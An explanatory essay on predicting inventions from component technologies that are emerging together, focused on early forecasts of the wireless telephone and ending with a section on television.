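# Predicting inventions whose component technologies are emerging together

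## What does it mean to foresee an invention from its components?

People described the wireless telephone long before anyone could build it. In 1901 a correspondent of the London *Spectator*, quoted by the *Los Angeles Times* in *The Wireless Age* (1901), predicted that men and women would some day "carry wireless telephones as today we carry a card case or camera". By then the telephone was a quarter-century old, and physicists had been producing radio waves in the laboratory since Heinrich Hertz's experiments in the late 1880s.

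To foresee an invention from its components is to predict it because the things it needs already exist or are under development. The claim examined here is that when those components are emerging together, naming the invention is easier than it later looks to people who know only the forecast and the finished product. McCurdy (2012) makes an informal version of this claim in *Predicting Wireless Telephony*, a personal blog post. He argues that because radio came soon after the telegraph and the telephone, person-to-person talk without wires was the easiest next step to predict. He adds that the microchip, the satellite and the World Wide Web were not yet in view, so the ease extended only to that next step.

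The claim is only about how much unusual insight a correct prediction required, and so how much credit the forecaster deserves. It does not mean that forecasters are usually right, or that an invention must follow once its parts exist. Someone can name the right invention and be wrong about how it will work, when it will arrive and its price, and the same reasoning can predict inventions that never arrive.

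### Components, gaps and integration

A component is a device, material, method or piece of knowledge that an invention needs in order to work. It counts as a demonstrated component if someone has shown it to work, however crudely, by the time of the forecast. This standard is deliberately low, so radio signalling counts as a demonstrated component in the early 1890s, even though nobody could then send and receive radio signals over more than a few hundred metres.

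A known gap is a component that forecasters can name but nobody has yet demonstrated. In *Some Possibilities of Electricity* (1892), the physicist William Crookes listed several for wireless telegraphy, including a receiver that would respond only to one band of wavelengths. Forecasters usually know what the missing component must do, but not what device will eventually do it. In 1892, someone could ask for a better receiver without any notion of the vacuum tube.

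An unknown gap is a necessary component that nobody had identified when the forecast was made. A telephone the size of a card case was not possible until the invention of the transistor, which no forecaster had listed in 1901. According to the entry *Prediction* in the *Encyclopedia of Science Fiction*, science-fiction writers missed it too, and focused on robots while computers transformed the world around them. Forecasters cannot list unknown gaps in advance. They can at most check how often earlier lists of requirements proved incomplete.

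Integration means making the components work together at a useful size, cost and reliability. A patent dispute about car pedals is one example, described in Justice Anthony Kennedy's opinion for the U.S. Supreme Court, which the intellectual-property agency WIPO republishes. Inventors had been designing adjustable pedals since the 1970s, and Chevrolet was fitting electronic pedal sensors to trucks in 1994. One inventor, Rixon, combined the two by putting the sensor in the footpad of an adjustable pedal. Both components worked, but the wires between them chafed as the driver pressed and released the pedal. Another inventor, Smith, had already explained in a 1990 filing that the sensor belonged on a fixed part of the assembly.

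In the U.S. Supreme Court case *KSR International Co. v. Teleflex, Inc* (2007), the trial court had thought that the state of the industry would lead "inevitably" to combinations of sensors and adjustable pedals. This is a legal version of the claim about components. An appeals court reversed the trial court's decision, but the Supreme Court sided with the trial court. The Supreme Court also warned that showing that each element of an invention was already known does not by itself prove the combination obvious, because inventions "in most, if not all, instances rely upon building blocks long since uncovered". If nearly everything new is a combination of old things, the existence of the parts is not enough to predict which combination will appear next. There must also be a reason to put those parts together. The reason for the wireless telephone was plain, because people already used telephones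 and the wires tied them to a wall.

Components also mature at different speeds. The National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) lists this unevenness among the regularities in TRIZ, a Russian method for solving inventive problems that forecasters have borrowed. Its example is the desktop computer, whose processor, disk, printer and communications links developed at different rates. Such unevenness is more likely in more complex systems, and the slowest necessary component holds back the whole system.

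### What a forecast can state

The council defines a technology forecast as a prediction of the "invention, timing, characteristics, dimensions, performance, or rate of diffusion" of something useful. To judge old forecasts, we need to separate only four kinds of statement: what the invention will do, how it will work, when it will arrive, and how widely people will use it.

The 1901 letter shows why a forecast should be marked separately on what a device will do, how it will work and when it will arrive. Its writer was right about what the device would do, including that a caller would tune in to a number (he suggested 39,451) to reach a particular person, and that ordinary men and women would carry it. He was badly wrong about how it would work, since he expected the signals to travel as "underground radiations" that people would pick up through their walking sticks or boots. He said only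 that it would happen "some day", so his timing could never be proved wrong.

Existing components are a good guide to what an invention will do, because an older device often does most of it already. They are a poorer guide to how it will work, since several mechanisms may do the same job. Its arrival date depends on gaps that nobody has closed, and its use depends on prices and habits that a list of parts leaves out. *The manifold problems of technology forecasting* includes wireless telephony among the technologies whose success surprised even some inventors and promoters, so people could identify an invention correctly and still misjudge how widely it would be used.

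Each detail a futurist adds to a forecast makes it more likely to be wrong, though it seldom feels that way, and the added detail may make the futurist sound better informed. The essay *Conjunction Fallacy* describes an experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman in which one group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and another estimated the chance of both that suspension and a Soviet invasion of Poland. The second group gave higher estimates, although the two events together cannot be more likely than the suspension alone. Hundreds of studies have since examined how people judge combined probabilities, and *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities* notes that this error appears in a wide range of populations.

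### The arithmetic of several components

Suppose that an invention needs four components, and that each has a 90% chance of being ready by a certain date. Suppose too that they are independent, meaning that news about one gives no information about the others. The chance that all four are ready is then

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.66,

or about 66%. Four near-certainties together make a bet at roughly two in three.

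If one of the four is instead a difficult known gap with only a 20% chance, the total falls to 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.2, or about 15%. Making the other three certain would raise the total only to 20%. A second, independent route to the difficult component, also with a 20% chance, would help more. The chance that at least one route succeeds would be 1 − (0.8 × 0.8), or 36%, and the total would rise to 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.36, or about 26%. Someone judging such a forecast should therefore look hardest at the weakest component and at how many separate groups or methods might provide it.

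Real components often violate the convenient assumption of independence. They may share a cause, such as a single theory, a single funder or a war that redirects every laboratory. If the four 90% components always succeeded or failed together, the chance that all four succeed would be 90% rather than 66%; if no two ever failed together, it would be 60%. For alternative routes, a shared cause lowers the chance of success. Two routes that rest on the same unproven principle amount to one route, and the 26% drops back to 15%.

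Components can also partly substitute for one another. Crookes saw that if engineers learned to aim radio waves in a beam, the receiver would not need to be so sensitive. A fixed probability of developing "the receiver" cannot account for this, because how sensitive the receiver must be depends on what else has worked.

The multiplication also gives only the chance that the listed components are ready, without accounting for whether anyone has made them work together. If integration has a 70% chance of success, the original 66% falls to 46%. Unknown gaps lower the figure further, by an amount nobody can calculate from the list. All these probabilities are for a single date, and most would rise given another thirty years. A forecaster may therefore be safe in saying that an invention will come but wrong to expect it within a decade.

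### Hindsight and the survival of famous hits

People who read an old forecast already know what happened. Once people know how an event turned out, they think it was easier to predict than it really was, an error that Roese and Vohs (2012) describe in *Hindsight Bias*. In the classic experiments, reported in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (first published in 1975), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave students short accounts of obscure events, such as the British campaign against the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814, with four possible endings. Some students read only the account, while others read an extra sentence that presented one of the endings as the true one. All then estimated how likely each ending had been. In all 24 comparisons, the students who had read an ending rated it likelier than those who had not, by 10.8 percentage points on average. Students who read only the account gave a British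 victory a 34% chance, while those told that the British had won gave it 57%.

Knowing the ending also changed which facts seemed to matter. The fact that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses" seemed much more important to students who believed the British had won than to those who believed the Gurkhas had. This shift in attention makes old forecasts look better than they were. A reader who owns a mobile phone notices the words "wireless telephones" in the 1901 letter and overlooks the boots.

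Hindsight can also make an invention seem easier to foresee from its components than it was. Mandel (2006), in *Patently Non-Obvious*, tested this bias for patents by asking mock jurors to consider fictitious inventions. Jurors who did not know the inventor's solution were substantially more likely to judge it non-obvious than those who did, the 271 Patent Blog (2006) reports. Jury instructions that warned against the bias did not reduce it. So even if the wireless telephone seems a natural step from its parts today, that does not show it was easy to foresee.

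We need testimony from before the outcome was known. In November 1892, for example, *A Dreamy View of Mr. Preece's Experiment* in *The Spectator* described sending messages without a connecting wire as an idea that had for some time been "floating among experts in electricity". Its writer knew nothing of mobile phones, so the remark is the right sort of evidence, although it concerns messages and not speech.

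The strength of hindsight bias in any given case is uncertain. Roese and Vohs count more than 800 papers on it, and Meuer (2022) cites earlier work that found it in Wikipedia articles, which matters for anyone who learns the history of technology there. But FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* records three replications of Fischhoff's study, of which one, with 890 participants, succeeded and two failed. In *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, participants' memories of their own expectations shifted towards the outcome, but their ratings of how foreseeable and inevitable it had been fell. The bias looks real but uneven, so a historian cannot correct for it by a fixed amount. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) reports that warnings have no discernible effect on the bias, though helping people to reconstruct past perspectives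 might reduce it.

The forecasts people still read are also a selected sample. The *Encyclopedia of Science Fiction* lists many celebrated hits but concludes that they prove very little, since for every correct prediction a dozen (an impression, not a count) were wrong or came true only if one stretches the facts. Some of the hits are less impressive than they seem. Working submarines had existed since at least the eighteenth century, though many people think Jules Verne invented the submarine in 1870.

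Selection of this sort can make lucky forecasters look skilled. Suppose 200 writers each publish ten forecasts, every one with a 5% chance of coming true. On average, they will get 100 forecasts right between them, enough to fill an anthology, and about two of the writers will get three or more right despite being no better at forecasting than the rest.

One success can also lead a reviewer to judge a mostly failed list of predictions favourably. The science-fiction author Arthur C. Clarke made ten predictions for 1985 to 2030, including a return to the Moon in 1990, commercial fusion power in 2000 and a crewed flight to Mars in 2005. The TRIZ Journal counted only one as fulfilled, a wrist telephone for 1990, and did so by accepting the mobile phone in its place. It still called the list "rather good" because, in its view, the success of mobile phones more than made up for the failures. Two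 further deadlines, for space cities in 2010 and a Mars base in 2020, have since passed.

Documents that correctly predict an invention often contain wrong predictions too. In *Future Electrical Development* (1892), Elihu Thompson foresaw electric trains and cheap aluminium, but he also predicted electric gardening. In the article in which he foresaw wireless telegraphy, Crookes also told electrical engineers that they should aim at "nothing less than the control of the weather".

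## How was the wireless telephone foreseen?

In 1880, four years after Alexander Graham Bell patented the telephone, he and Sumner Tainter sent speech without a wire. Their photophone used selenium, which conducts electricity better in light than in the dark. A speaker's voice varied the brightness of a beam of light, which varied the current through a piece of selenium at the far end, and a telephone there turned the current back into speech. In *On the Production and Reproduction of Sound by Light*, Bell reported a range of 213 metres and expected the method to work as far as a beam could reach. He conceded that others might have had the same idea, since the knowledge behind it had spread "throughout the civilized world", and he listed three people who had come close. Fahie (1900) wrote in *A History of Wireless Telegraphy, 1838-1899* that he too had worked out a photophone, in June 1880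 while stationed in Teheran, before he knew of Bell's.

Light carries signals poorly because walls and fog block it. Radio waves pass through both, and the inventor David Hughes probably used them from 1879 to send signals from one part of a house to another, though others discouraged him from continuing. Hertz then proved by experiment that such waves existed, and Oliver Lodge was studying them in England.

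Hertz also supplied a component that the Munich telegraph pioneer Carl August Steinheil had identified as missing half a century earlier. In 1838 Steinheil signalled through the ground, without a connecting wire, over distances of up to 50 feet. He wrote that telegraphy could do without wires entirely if people had something that was to electricity what the eye is to light, but he thought it unlikely that they ever would. Fahie noted in a footnote to this passage that Hertz's "electric eye" had since met this need.

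### What Crookes claimed in 1892

Crookes began his passage on wireless telegraphy with what experimenters could already do. They could generate waves of any length from a few feet upwards and keep up a succession of them. They could aim some of these waves by bending them through large lenses of pitch. A distant experimenter could pick up at least some of them on a suitable instrument, and the two could exchange messages in Morse code if they had agreed on signals. He said this already worked over a few hundred yards, and that he had helped with such experiments in a house some years before (these were Hughes's).

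He then listed what remained to be discovered: simpler and more reliable ways to generate waves of every length, more sensitive and selective receivers, and better ways to aim the waves. He thought the receiver would be the hardest. Each item was an improvement on something that already worked in a laboratory. For the selective receiver, he could also point to a working example in nature, the human eye, which responds only to a narrow range of wavelengths.

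Crookes used these parts to imagine two friends with tuned sets. If both stayed in known places, they could aim their waves at each other to keep their messages private. If they were moving about, each would turn a screw to set the instrument to an agreed wavelength, say 50 yards, and the receiver would respond only to waves between 45 and 55 yards. An eavesdropper would have to search through "millions of possible wave-lengths", and the friends could also use a code. He had described private, two-way communication between people on the move, but in Morse code, and he did not mention speech.

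Crookes thought that the supply of wavelengths was practically unlimited, but his own figures imply otherwise. A band from 45 to 55 yards has a top that is 55/45, or about 1.22, times its bottom. Suppose that the usable waves run from 1 yard to 3,000 miles, which is 5.28 million yards. The number of bands of that proportion that fit side by side is

ln(5,280,000) ÷ ln(55/45) ≈ 15.5 ÷ 0.20 ≈ 77.

About 77 pairs of friends in any one neighbourhood could therefore have exchanged messages at once without overhearing one another. Sharper tuning would make room for more, but Crookes had not foreseen the problem of crowding, which later held up the mobile telephone for decades. The 1901 letter to *The Spectator*, which gave each person a private number, did not account for crowding either.

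Crookes wrote that people might "any day" hear that wireless telegraphy had become a fact, which was slightly optimistic for the telegraph. According to Hong's *Wireless*, Guglielmo Marconi invented and patented a practical system between 1895 and 1897. Effective tuning took a little longer. White's *Nikola Tesla* (2012) dates the American engineer John Stone Stone's patent application for it to February 1900 and Marconi's British patent to that April. The private sets that two friends could use on the move, which made the passage famous, took most of a century to arrive.

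### Later forecasts, from Dolbear to Tesla

The American physicist Amos Dolbear, who had experimented with wireless signalling, was less sure than Crookes which method would succeed. In *The Future of Electricity* (1893), he first described sending currents through the earth. He thought a circuit with one end in Greenland and the other in Brazil would produce signals that a telephone could pick up in a circuit between Norway and Liberia. He also described beams of Hertz's waves, limited only by the curvature of the earth and the sensitivity of the receiver. But he expected flashing a searchlight on the clouds to become the common method "in a short time", for weather reports and for ships in fog. Radio was adopted instead, and cloud signals remained a curiosity. Dolbear came closer than Crookes to the wireless telephone in one respect, since he reported hearing talk in a telephone fifty feet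 from the nearest circuit.

William Ayrton, a British professor of electrical engineering, made the forecast closest in purpose to the mobile telephone. In a February 1897 lecture on submarine cables, quoted by Fahie, he imagined a person calling a friend without knowing where the friend was. The friend might answer from the bottom of a coal mine or the middle of the Pacific, and if no answer came, the caller might conclude that the friend was dead. Ordinary telephones of the time could only reach a fixed place. Ayrton spoke of an "electro-magnetic voice" but used the verb "telegraph", so it is unclear whether he meant actual speech.

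Ayrton, who died in 1908, was also unusually careful about the date. He said the day would come "maybe when you and I are forgotten". Four years later he repeated the prophecy after a paper by Marconi. Electrical Review's *Syntonic Wireless Telegraphy* (1901) reports that he still thought it far away, though coming "within thinkable distance". He told the young people in the audience that he envied them because they might live to see it.

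Other people in 1897 expected the change much sooner. That April a speaker in the House of Commons warned the Post Office against laying many telephone wires until it knew what the new telegraphy would do. Fahie answered in 1899 that two years of experiments had "whittled down" its promise to small though important proportions, and that investors in the old system would have no reason to worry for a long time. The Los Angeles Times was similarly doubtful in its reply to the 1901 letter, remarking that wireless had so far produced more promises than results. These sceptics were right about the next few decades, and none of them said the change was impossible.

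By December 1900 the idea had reached a mass-market magazine, the Ladies' Home Journal (1900), which published a page of predictions for 2001 by John Elfreth Watkins. He claimed to have collected them from the country's "most learned and conservative minds", but did not name his sources. Watkins predicted that wireless telephone circuits would span the world, so that a husband in the middle of the Atlantic could talk to his wife in Chicago, and that callers would be connected without an operator. The forecast of wireless speech was explicit, and allowing a hundred years made it unlikely to be wrong on timing.

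Nikola Tesla, a pioneer of alternating-current power, made similar predictions for more than twenty years. In *The Future of the Wireless Art*, Tesla (1908) promised a cheap instrument "not bigger than a watch" that would let its owner hear music, speeches and sermons from anywhere. One plant would serve millions of them. This is closer to a pocket radio than to a telephone, and the businessman in the same passage makes his calls from a desk. In the better-known 1909 version, which Isegoria's *Tesla's Wireless Predictions* (2010) reprints from *Popular Mechanics*, Tesla went a little further and predicted that anyone would soon be able to carry an apparatus that sends messages around the world.

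Tesla was wrong about how the wireless telephone would work. He rejected Hertz's waves as wasteful and planned to send currents through the earth itself, which he believed would arrive without loss at any distance. White finds that until at least 1919 Tesla did not even believe that radio waves existed. His dates were wrong too. In *Nikola Tesla's Forecast for 1908* (Tesla, 1908), published in *The World* that January, he predicted wireless telephone calls across the Atlantic before the end of the year and invited the newspaper to check. In *Tesla Says He Can Harness All The Wireless Currents* (1909), he hoped to finish a plant by the following summer that would make it as easy to telephone Melbourne from New York as to talk across a room. AT&T first sent speech across the Atlantic by radio in a 1915 test, and a public service opened in 1927.

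The 1909 interview has the form of a forecast from components. Tesla listed six inventions that his system combined and said that his experiments had "absolutely demonstrated" the result, but they had not, because the lossless earth current does not exist. A forecaster's claim that a component has been demonstrated is therefore weak evidence, especially when he is seeking support for that component.

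The New York writer Robert Sloss gave the fullest account of daily life with such a device, in a German book of 1910 about the world in a hundred years. In *The Wireless Century*, he imagined everyone with a pocket receiver, perhaps fixed to the hat. A caller would set an indicator to another person's number, and that person would feel or hear a signal and decide whether to answer. He did not expect people to carry transmitters in towns, because every street, bus and train would have public sending stations. This was a sensible guess, since receivers were already shrinking and transmitters were not. Sloss noted that some experimenters were picking up messages with an umbrella for an aerial and a receiver no bigger than a pillbox.

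Sloss insisted that nearly everything he described already worked. He wrote that Arco in Germany, Lee de Forest in America and Valdemar Poulsen in Denmark had shown that speech could travel 400 to 500 miles by wireless. Budapest already had a spoken newspaper, though it came by wire. He admitted that two problems Crookes had listed eighteen years earlier were still far from solved. Receivers were not sensitive enough, and a signal spread in every direction instead of going only to the person called.

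Tesla's most quoted prediction came last. He told the journalist John B. Kennedy that people would see and hear one another across thousands of miles with instruments, and that "a man will be able to carry one in his vest pocket" (Kennedy, *When Woman is Boss*, 1926). Snopes' *Did Nikola Tesla Describe Cell Phones in 1926?* (2021) confirms that the words are genuine. The vest pocket, which especially impressed the writer of the blog Computational Complexity, was by then the least original part of the prediction. Wythoff's *Pocket Wireless and the Shape of Media to Come, 1899–1922* traces numerous pocket receivers that inventors and tinkerers had already produced, along with others that appeared only in journalism and fiction.

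Scored separately on function, mechanism, date and use, the forecasts compare as follows.

| Forecast | Function | Mechanism | Date | Use | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crookes, 1892 | Private Morse messages, even on the move | Tuned radio waves | "Any day" | Any two friends within range | Telegraphy within about five years; personal sets took most of a century |
| Dolbear, 1893 | Signals without a connecting wire | Earth currents, radio beams or light on clouds | Soon for clouds, none for radio | Ships, lighthouses, weather reports | Right to include radio, wrong about which method was close |
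| Ayrton, 1897 | Calling a friend whose whereabouts are unknown | Tuned electromagnetic signals | Perhaps after his audience was forgotten | Anyone, anywhere | Right on function and on the long wait; cables did not disappear |
| Watkins, 1900 | Speech across oceans, with automatic connection | Wireless circuits, otherwise unspecified | By 2001 | Families, ordinary callers | Right |
| Tesla, 1908–09 | Watch-sized receiver, worldwide calls | Currents through the earth | Within a few years | Business people and mass audiences | Function largely right, mechanism and date wrong |
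| Sloss, 1910 | Pocket receiver with a personal number, and pictures | Tuned radio waves, public sending stations | Within a century, much of it sooner | Everyone | Right on function and use; phones came to include the transmitter |
| Tesla, 1926 | Seeing and hearing anyone at a distance | "Wireless", left vague | None for the pocket instrument | A man with a vest pocket | Function right |

The forecasts were by far the most accurate about function. Their dates were accurate only where the forecaster allowed several decades or more, as Ayrton and Watkins did. The forecasts were also not independent, because Crookes's article was widely known, and Sewall's *Wireless Telegraphy* (1903) was already collecting the predictions of Crookes, Tesla and Ayrton. Seven similar forecasts are therefore much weaker evidence of foresight than seven independent ones would be.

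### Why speech needed more than Morse

Early radio transmitters used sparks, each of which produced a burst of waves that died away almost at once. These bursts were enough for Morse code, because the operator sends short and long runs of sparks and the receiver only has to distinguish a signal from silence. In speech, the air pressure rises and falls hundreds or thousands of times a second, and the strength of the radio wave has to vary with it. If the wave keeps dying out, the interruptions drown out the voice.

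Bell had met the same difficulty with light. He distinguished an "undulatory" beam, whose strength follows the voice, from one that is merely interrupted, which can produce a musical note but not words. So in 1892, anyone who had read Bell's paper could have worked out that a radio telephone would need a steady wave. Nobody yet had a good source of one, and Crookes, who was writing about Morse code, did not list one.

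Reginald Fessenden, a Canadian inventor, sent the first intelligible speech by radio in December 1900, the month Watkins's page appeared. He sent it about a mile in Maryland, using about 10,000 sparks a second so that the bursts of radio waves nearly ran together, but the speech was very noisy. Poulsen produced continuous waves from an electric arc in 1903, and in 1906 Fessenden demonstrated telephony from Brant Rock, Massachusetts, with a high-speed generator that produced them directly.

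The receiver had to change as well. Marconi had used a coherer, a tube of metal filings that began to conduct when a wave arrived and kept conducting until something tapped it, so it could register dots and dashes but not speech. Fessenden's electrolytic detector, from the early 1900s, could receive speech because its current varied with the strength of the wave. Crystal detectors, which came a few years later, could also do this and were cheaper.

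Neither detector could amplify a faint signal. De Forest's audion of 1906, a vacuum tube with a control grid, eventually did, but engineers learned to use it properly as an amplifier only from about 1912. The same kind of tube could also generate steady waves. Crookes had asked for a more sensitive receiver, and amplification met that need in a way he had not suggested. AT&T's transatlantic test of 1915 depended on vacuum tubes at both ends.

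Even then, these advances gave people a wireless telephone that they could not carry. In 1946 AT&T opened a commercial service for cars in St Louis. The equipment weighed nearly 80 pounds, and AT&T's *Advanced Mobile Phone Service (AMPS)* explains that one transmitter on a central tower served the whole area, with only a handful of channels for all the subscribers. Each call took up a channel throughout the city, however close the car was to the tower. Mobile telephony therefore gained a reputation as a crowded service for an elite, according to *A Brief History of Mobile Communications*.

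Douglas Ring of Bell Labs, AT&T's research arm, proposed a way round the shortage in a memo that Wikipedia's *Douglas H. Ring* dates to 11 December 1947. He would replace the single powerful transmitter with many weak ones, each serving a small area called a cell. Neighbouring cells would use different frequencies, but cells further apart could reuse the same ones, and the network would switch a call from cell to cell as the car moved.

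Suppose a city has 350 channels. One central tower can carry 350 calls at a time. If the city is divided into 70 cells and the channels into seven sets of 50, arranged so that neighbouring cells never use the same set, each cell can carry 50 calls and the city can carry 70 × 50 = 3,500. With only 14 channels, though, each cell would have two, and a third caller would have to wait even if nobody in the next cell were making a call. The Bell Labs engineer Frenkiel explains that this is why a cellular system made economic sense only with many channels.

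In his memo, which was about vehicles, Ring wrote that the final objective "cannot be realized for a long time to come" (quoted in Morven's *More information on “Ring’s Ma Bell”*). Bell Labs physicists demonstrated the transistor that same month, but a telephone could not fit in a hand until transistors became cheap and reliable and engineers could put many of them on one chip. The network also needed computers to keep track of moving callers.

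Regulation caused some of the delay. AT&T asked the US communications regulator, the FCC, for more radio spectrum in the 1940s and again in 1958. According to IEEE-USA, the FCC offered none until 1968, when it asked the company for a proposal to use television channels that broadcasters had left largely idle. Even a forecaster who had identified every necessary component would have had to guess when the regulator would make spectrum available.

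Martin Cooper of Motorola made a call from a handheld cellular telephone in front of reporters in April 1973. Commercial cellular service began in Chicago in 1983, as IT Certification Network's *Cellular, True Mobility for the Masses* (2011) recounts. That was 91 years after Crookes's article and 83 years after Fessenden's noisy one-mile voice transmission. Crookes had named one obstacle, the need for a sensitive and selective receiver, but neither he nor his successors up to 1910 listed the transistor, frequency reuse or the computer-controlled network. These unforeseen requirements account for much of the error in the predicted dates.

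### The same authors' other predictions

If Crookes and the others were generally good at predicting the future, their other predictions should have been about as accurate, but if they did well mainly where working components guided them, the predictions they made without such components should have been less accurate.

Crookes's article offers some support for the second view. He listed no working apparatus for controlling the weather. He mentioned reports of attempts to make rain, suggested that electrical engineers might disperse thunderstorms and fog, and left the method to their "inspirations". A reader in 1892 could have seen that this was a different kind of claim from the wireless passage. By contrast, he called the electric treatment of sewage a demonstrated reality that needed only cheaper current. The use of arc lamps to help plants grow had also been demonstrated and needed only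 cheaper current, and lamps now light many commercial greenhouses.

Other parts of the article fit less well. Tesla had already lit vacuum tubes without wires, and Crookes thought this the ideal way to light a room, but it never became a common way to light homes. Crookes also suggested that electrical waves might carry thoughts from one brain to another, and he wrote of the "recognised cases of thought transference" as if the phenomenon were established. Dolbear made a different sort of mistake when he said of signalling to Mars that "we have the necessary outfit". He had the searchlight, but the exchange he imagined also required intelligent life on Mars.

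Watkins offers a larger sample of 28 predictions, each under its own heading. Five are about population, stature, spelling, exercise and schooling, and looking at components helps little in judging them. The other 23 involve a technique or device. The table sorts 20 of these by whether someone had shown the main components to work by 1900, and by whether an American of 2001 would have recognised the result. Both judgements come from comparing his page with the general history of technology, and neither is a published score.

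| | Largely right | Mixed | Largely wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Main components demonstrated (12)** | Photographs by telegraph; motor vehicles in place of horses; aerial warships and forts on wheels; opera by telephone | Piped hot and cold air; ready-cooked meals; protected and refrigerated food; water power in place of coal; city traffic above or below ground; 150-mile-an-hour trains; airships | Shopping by pneumatic tube |
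| **A main component not demonstrated (8)** | Seeing events around the world; wireless telephones | None | Extermination of mosquitoes and flies; ships to England in two days; no wild animals; strawberries as large as apples; peas as large as beets; black, blue and green roses |

Watkins seems to have predicted better when the component technologies already existed. Of his twelve predictions in that group, four were largely right and one was largely wrong. Of the eight that lacked a main component, six were largely wrong. He sometimes named the working component himself, as when he noted that people were already sending photographs by telegraph over short distances. Pneumatic tubes existed in 1900, as motor cars did, but they failed, more because of cost and convenience than missing technology.

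However, this pattern depends on a few judgements. Plant breeders had been enlarging fruit and flowers for generations, and Watkins pointed out that the pansy had been only half an inch across a century earlier. Drainage had already cleared mosquitoes from some places. If selective breeding and drainage count as demonstrated components, four of the failures move to the upper row. Watkins is then largely right in 4 of the 16 cases where the components existed and 2 of the 4 where they did not, so the comparison reverses. The wireless telephone could also move. It is in the lower row because nobody had a good source of continuous waves, but someone who thought the telephone and the radio telegraph were sufficient would put it in the upper row.

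The outcomes are just as open to argument. Watkins wrote that airships would not compete with ships and surface vehicles for passengers. He was right if "airship" means a dirigible, but badly wrong if it means any flying machine. His heading on war includes bombers, tanks and submarines, which came, but also telescopes with a range of a hundred miles. Hindsight may also lead anyone sorting the predictions today to look harder for missing components in the ones that failed. In a fairer test, one group of historians would judge the state of the components in 1900 without considering what happened later, and another group would judge the outcomes.

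The three headings left out of the table are in some ways better evidence, because each combines a prediction based on a working technique with a more speculative one. Refrigerated ships were already carrying meat from the southern hemisphere in 1900, and Watkins correctly predicted that fast refrigerated transport would bring fresh fruit from there in winter. Under the same heading, he said scientists would find out how to grow oranges in the suburbs of Philadelphia, which they have not. He expected farmers to use electric light and heated soil, as some now do, and to make plants grow larger by running electric currents through the ground, which never became normal practice. In medicine, five years after the discovery of X-rays, he foresaw doctors using "rays of invisible light" to look at a beating heart. He also expected electric currents to carry drugs through the skin to the lungs, but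 patients still swallow or inhale most of their drugs.

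## Does the pattern hold for other inventions?

Much as with the wireless telephone, people who knew the components of television, the communications satellite, the aeroplane and the nuclear chain reaction could often predict what was coming but were much worse at predicting when. The cases below range from television, which already worked crudely when its forecaster wrote, to the chain reaction, which depended on a fact of physics that nobody had yet discovered. All four arrived, so they cannot show how often the same reasoning predicts inventions that never do.

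### Television

Gilfillan (1912) predicted in *The Future Home Theater* that Americans would soon watch plays, lectures and baseball in their sitting rooms. Gilfillan, who later became known for a theory of invention, described two devices. One would send sound and a three-dimensional colour moving picture from a central theatre over telephone wires. The other would play recordings on a phonograph joined to a kinetoscope, Thomas Edison's motion-picture machine. A viewer could also telephone the public library and ask it to play a recording over the wire, which is close to video on demand.

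Most of the components worked in 1912. Two French companies were making talking films for cinemas. Budapest's spoken newspaper, which also carried music and plays, had been running for a dozen years, and a similar wired service had opened in Wilmington. Gilfillan cited Boris Rosing of St Petersburg, who had transmitted electric pictures of moving objects. The component known to be missing was a picture good enough to watch. Gilfillan said only that the apparatus was "not yet perfected". He thought the chief obstacles were human, such as teaching the public to want the new device and training playwrights for it.

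Gilfillan expected the electric theatre to reach a few theatre buildings in about five years and most homes within twenty, by 1932, unless the industries it threatened suppressed it. About 9% of American homes had television in 1950, and the share passed half in about 1954, some 22 years later than he predicted. Those sets received their pictures by radio, though he had expected wires. Cable television didn't reach half of American homes until the late 1980s, more than fifty years after his date.

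The main reason for the delay was the amount of detail in a picture. The Scottish engineer Alan Campbell Swinton explained in a lecture printed in Wireless World (1924) that a single varying current can represent any sound, but a picture consists of many patches of light, each of which has to appear in its proper place. An inventor could give each patch its own wire, but the physicist Shelford Bidwell had calculated that a 100-mile system with 90,000 wires would cost about £1.25 million. The alternative is scanning, which sends the patches one after another down the same wire. If the whole picture takes no more than a tenth of a second, the eye sees all the patches together.

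Even a picture as coarse as the worst newspaper illustrations would need about 160,000 patches a second. One cycle of an electric current can represent at most one light patch and one dark one, so the line would have to carry about 80,000 cycles a second. Long-distance telephone lines of the time carried up to roughly 3,000. Gilfillan's plan therefore needed lines with about 27 times the capacity of the ones he meant to use.

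In a 1908 letter to *Nature*, Campbell Swinton had proposed a way to scan fast enough. *The Iconoscope* (Tihanyi Glass, 1993) quotes the letter. He thought it "wildly impracticable" for moving machinery to perform 160,000 operations a second in step in the camera and receiver. He proposed using cathode rays, which are streams of electrons in a vacuum tube. A beam of them has almost no weight, so magnets can move it very quickly. One beam would sweep across the image in the camera while another swept across a fluorescent screen in the receiver. The receiver needed little that was new, since in 1897 Karl Ferdinand Braun had built a tube that drew curves on such a screen. Campbell Swinton recalled in *Electric Television* (Swinton, 1926) that he had the idea not long after Braun's invention. Rosing had also proposed a cathode-ray receiver by 1907, so at least two people saw that cathode-ray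 tubes could be used for television.

The camera was the part known to be missing, and Campbell Swinton described this gap more candidly than Gilfillan did. He wrote in 1908 that possibly no known effect of light on electricity was strong and quick enough, and that television would become possible if someone discovered one. In 1911 he published a fuller design, in which the beam swept over a screen of tiny metal cubes, each insulated from the next. He said that nobody had built it and that it would probably need much modification. His own trials with a selenium plate, some time before 1914, went badly.

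Campbell-Swinton correctly predicted how television would eventually work but gave no date. *A.A. Campbell-Swinton (1863–1930)* (1998) puts the wait for workable electronic designs, by Kálmán Tihanyi, Philo Farnsworth and Vladimir Zworykin, at about two decades. His 1908 letter left out two things television needed, a way to amplify the camera's faint signal, which the vacuum tube later supplied, and charge storage. A beam that visits 16,000 patches in turn spends only one 16,000th of the time on each, and a simple camera wastes the light that falls on a patch the rest of the time. Tihanyi's 1926 design let each patch build up charge until the beam returned, so the signal could in principle be thousands of times stronger. The BBC began regular electronic broadcasts in 1936.

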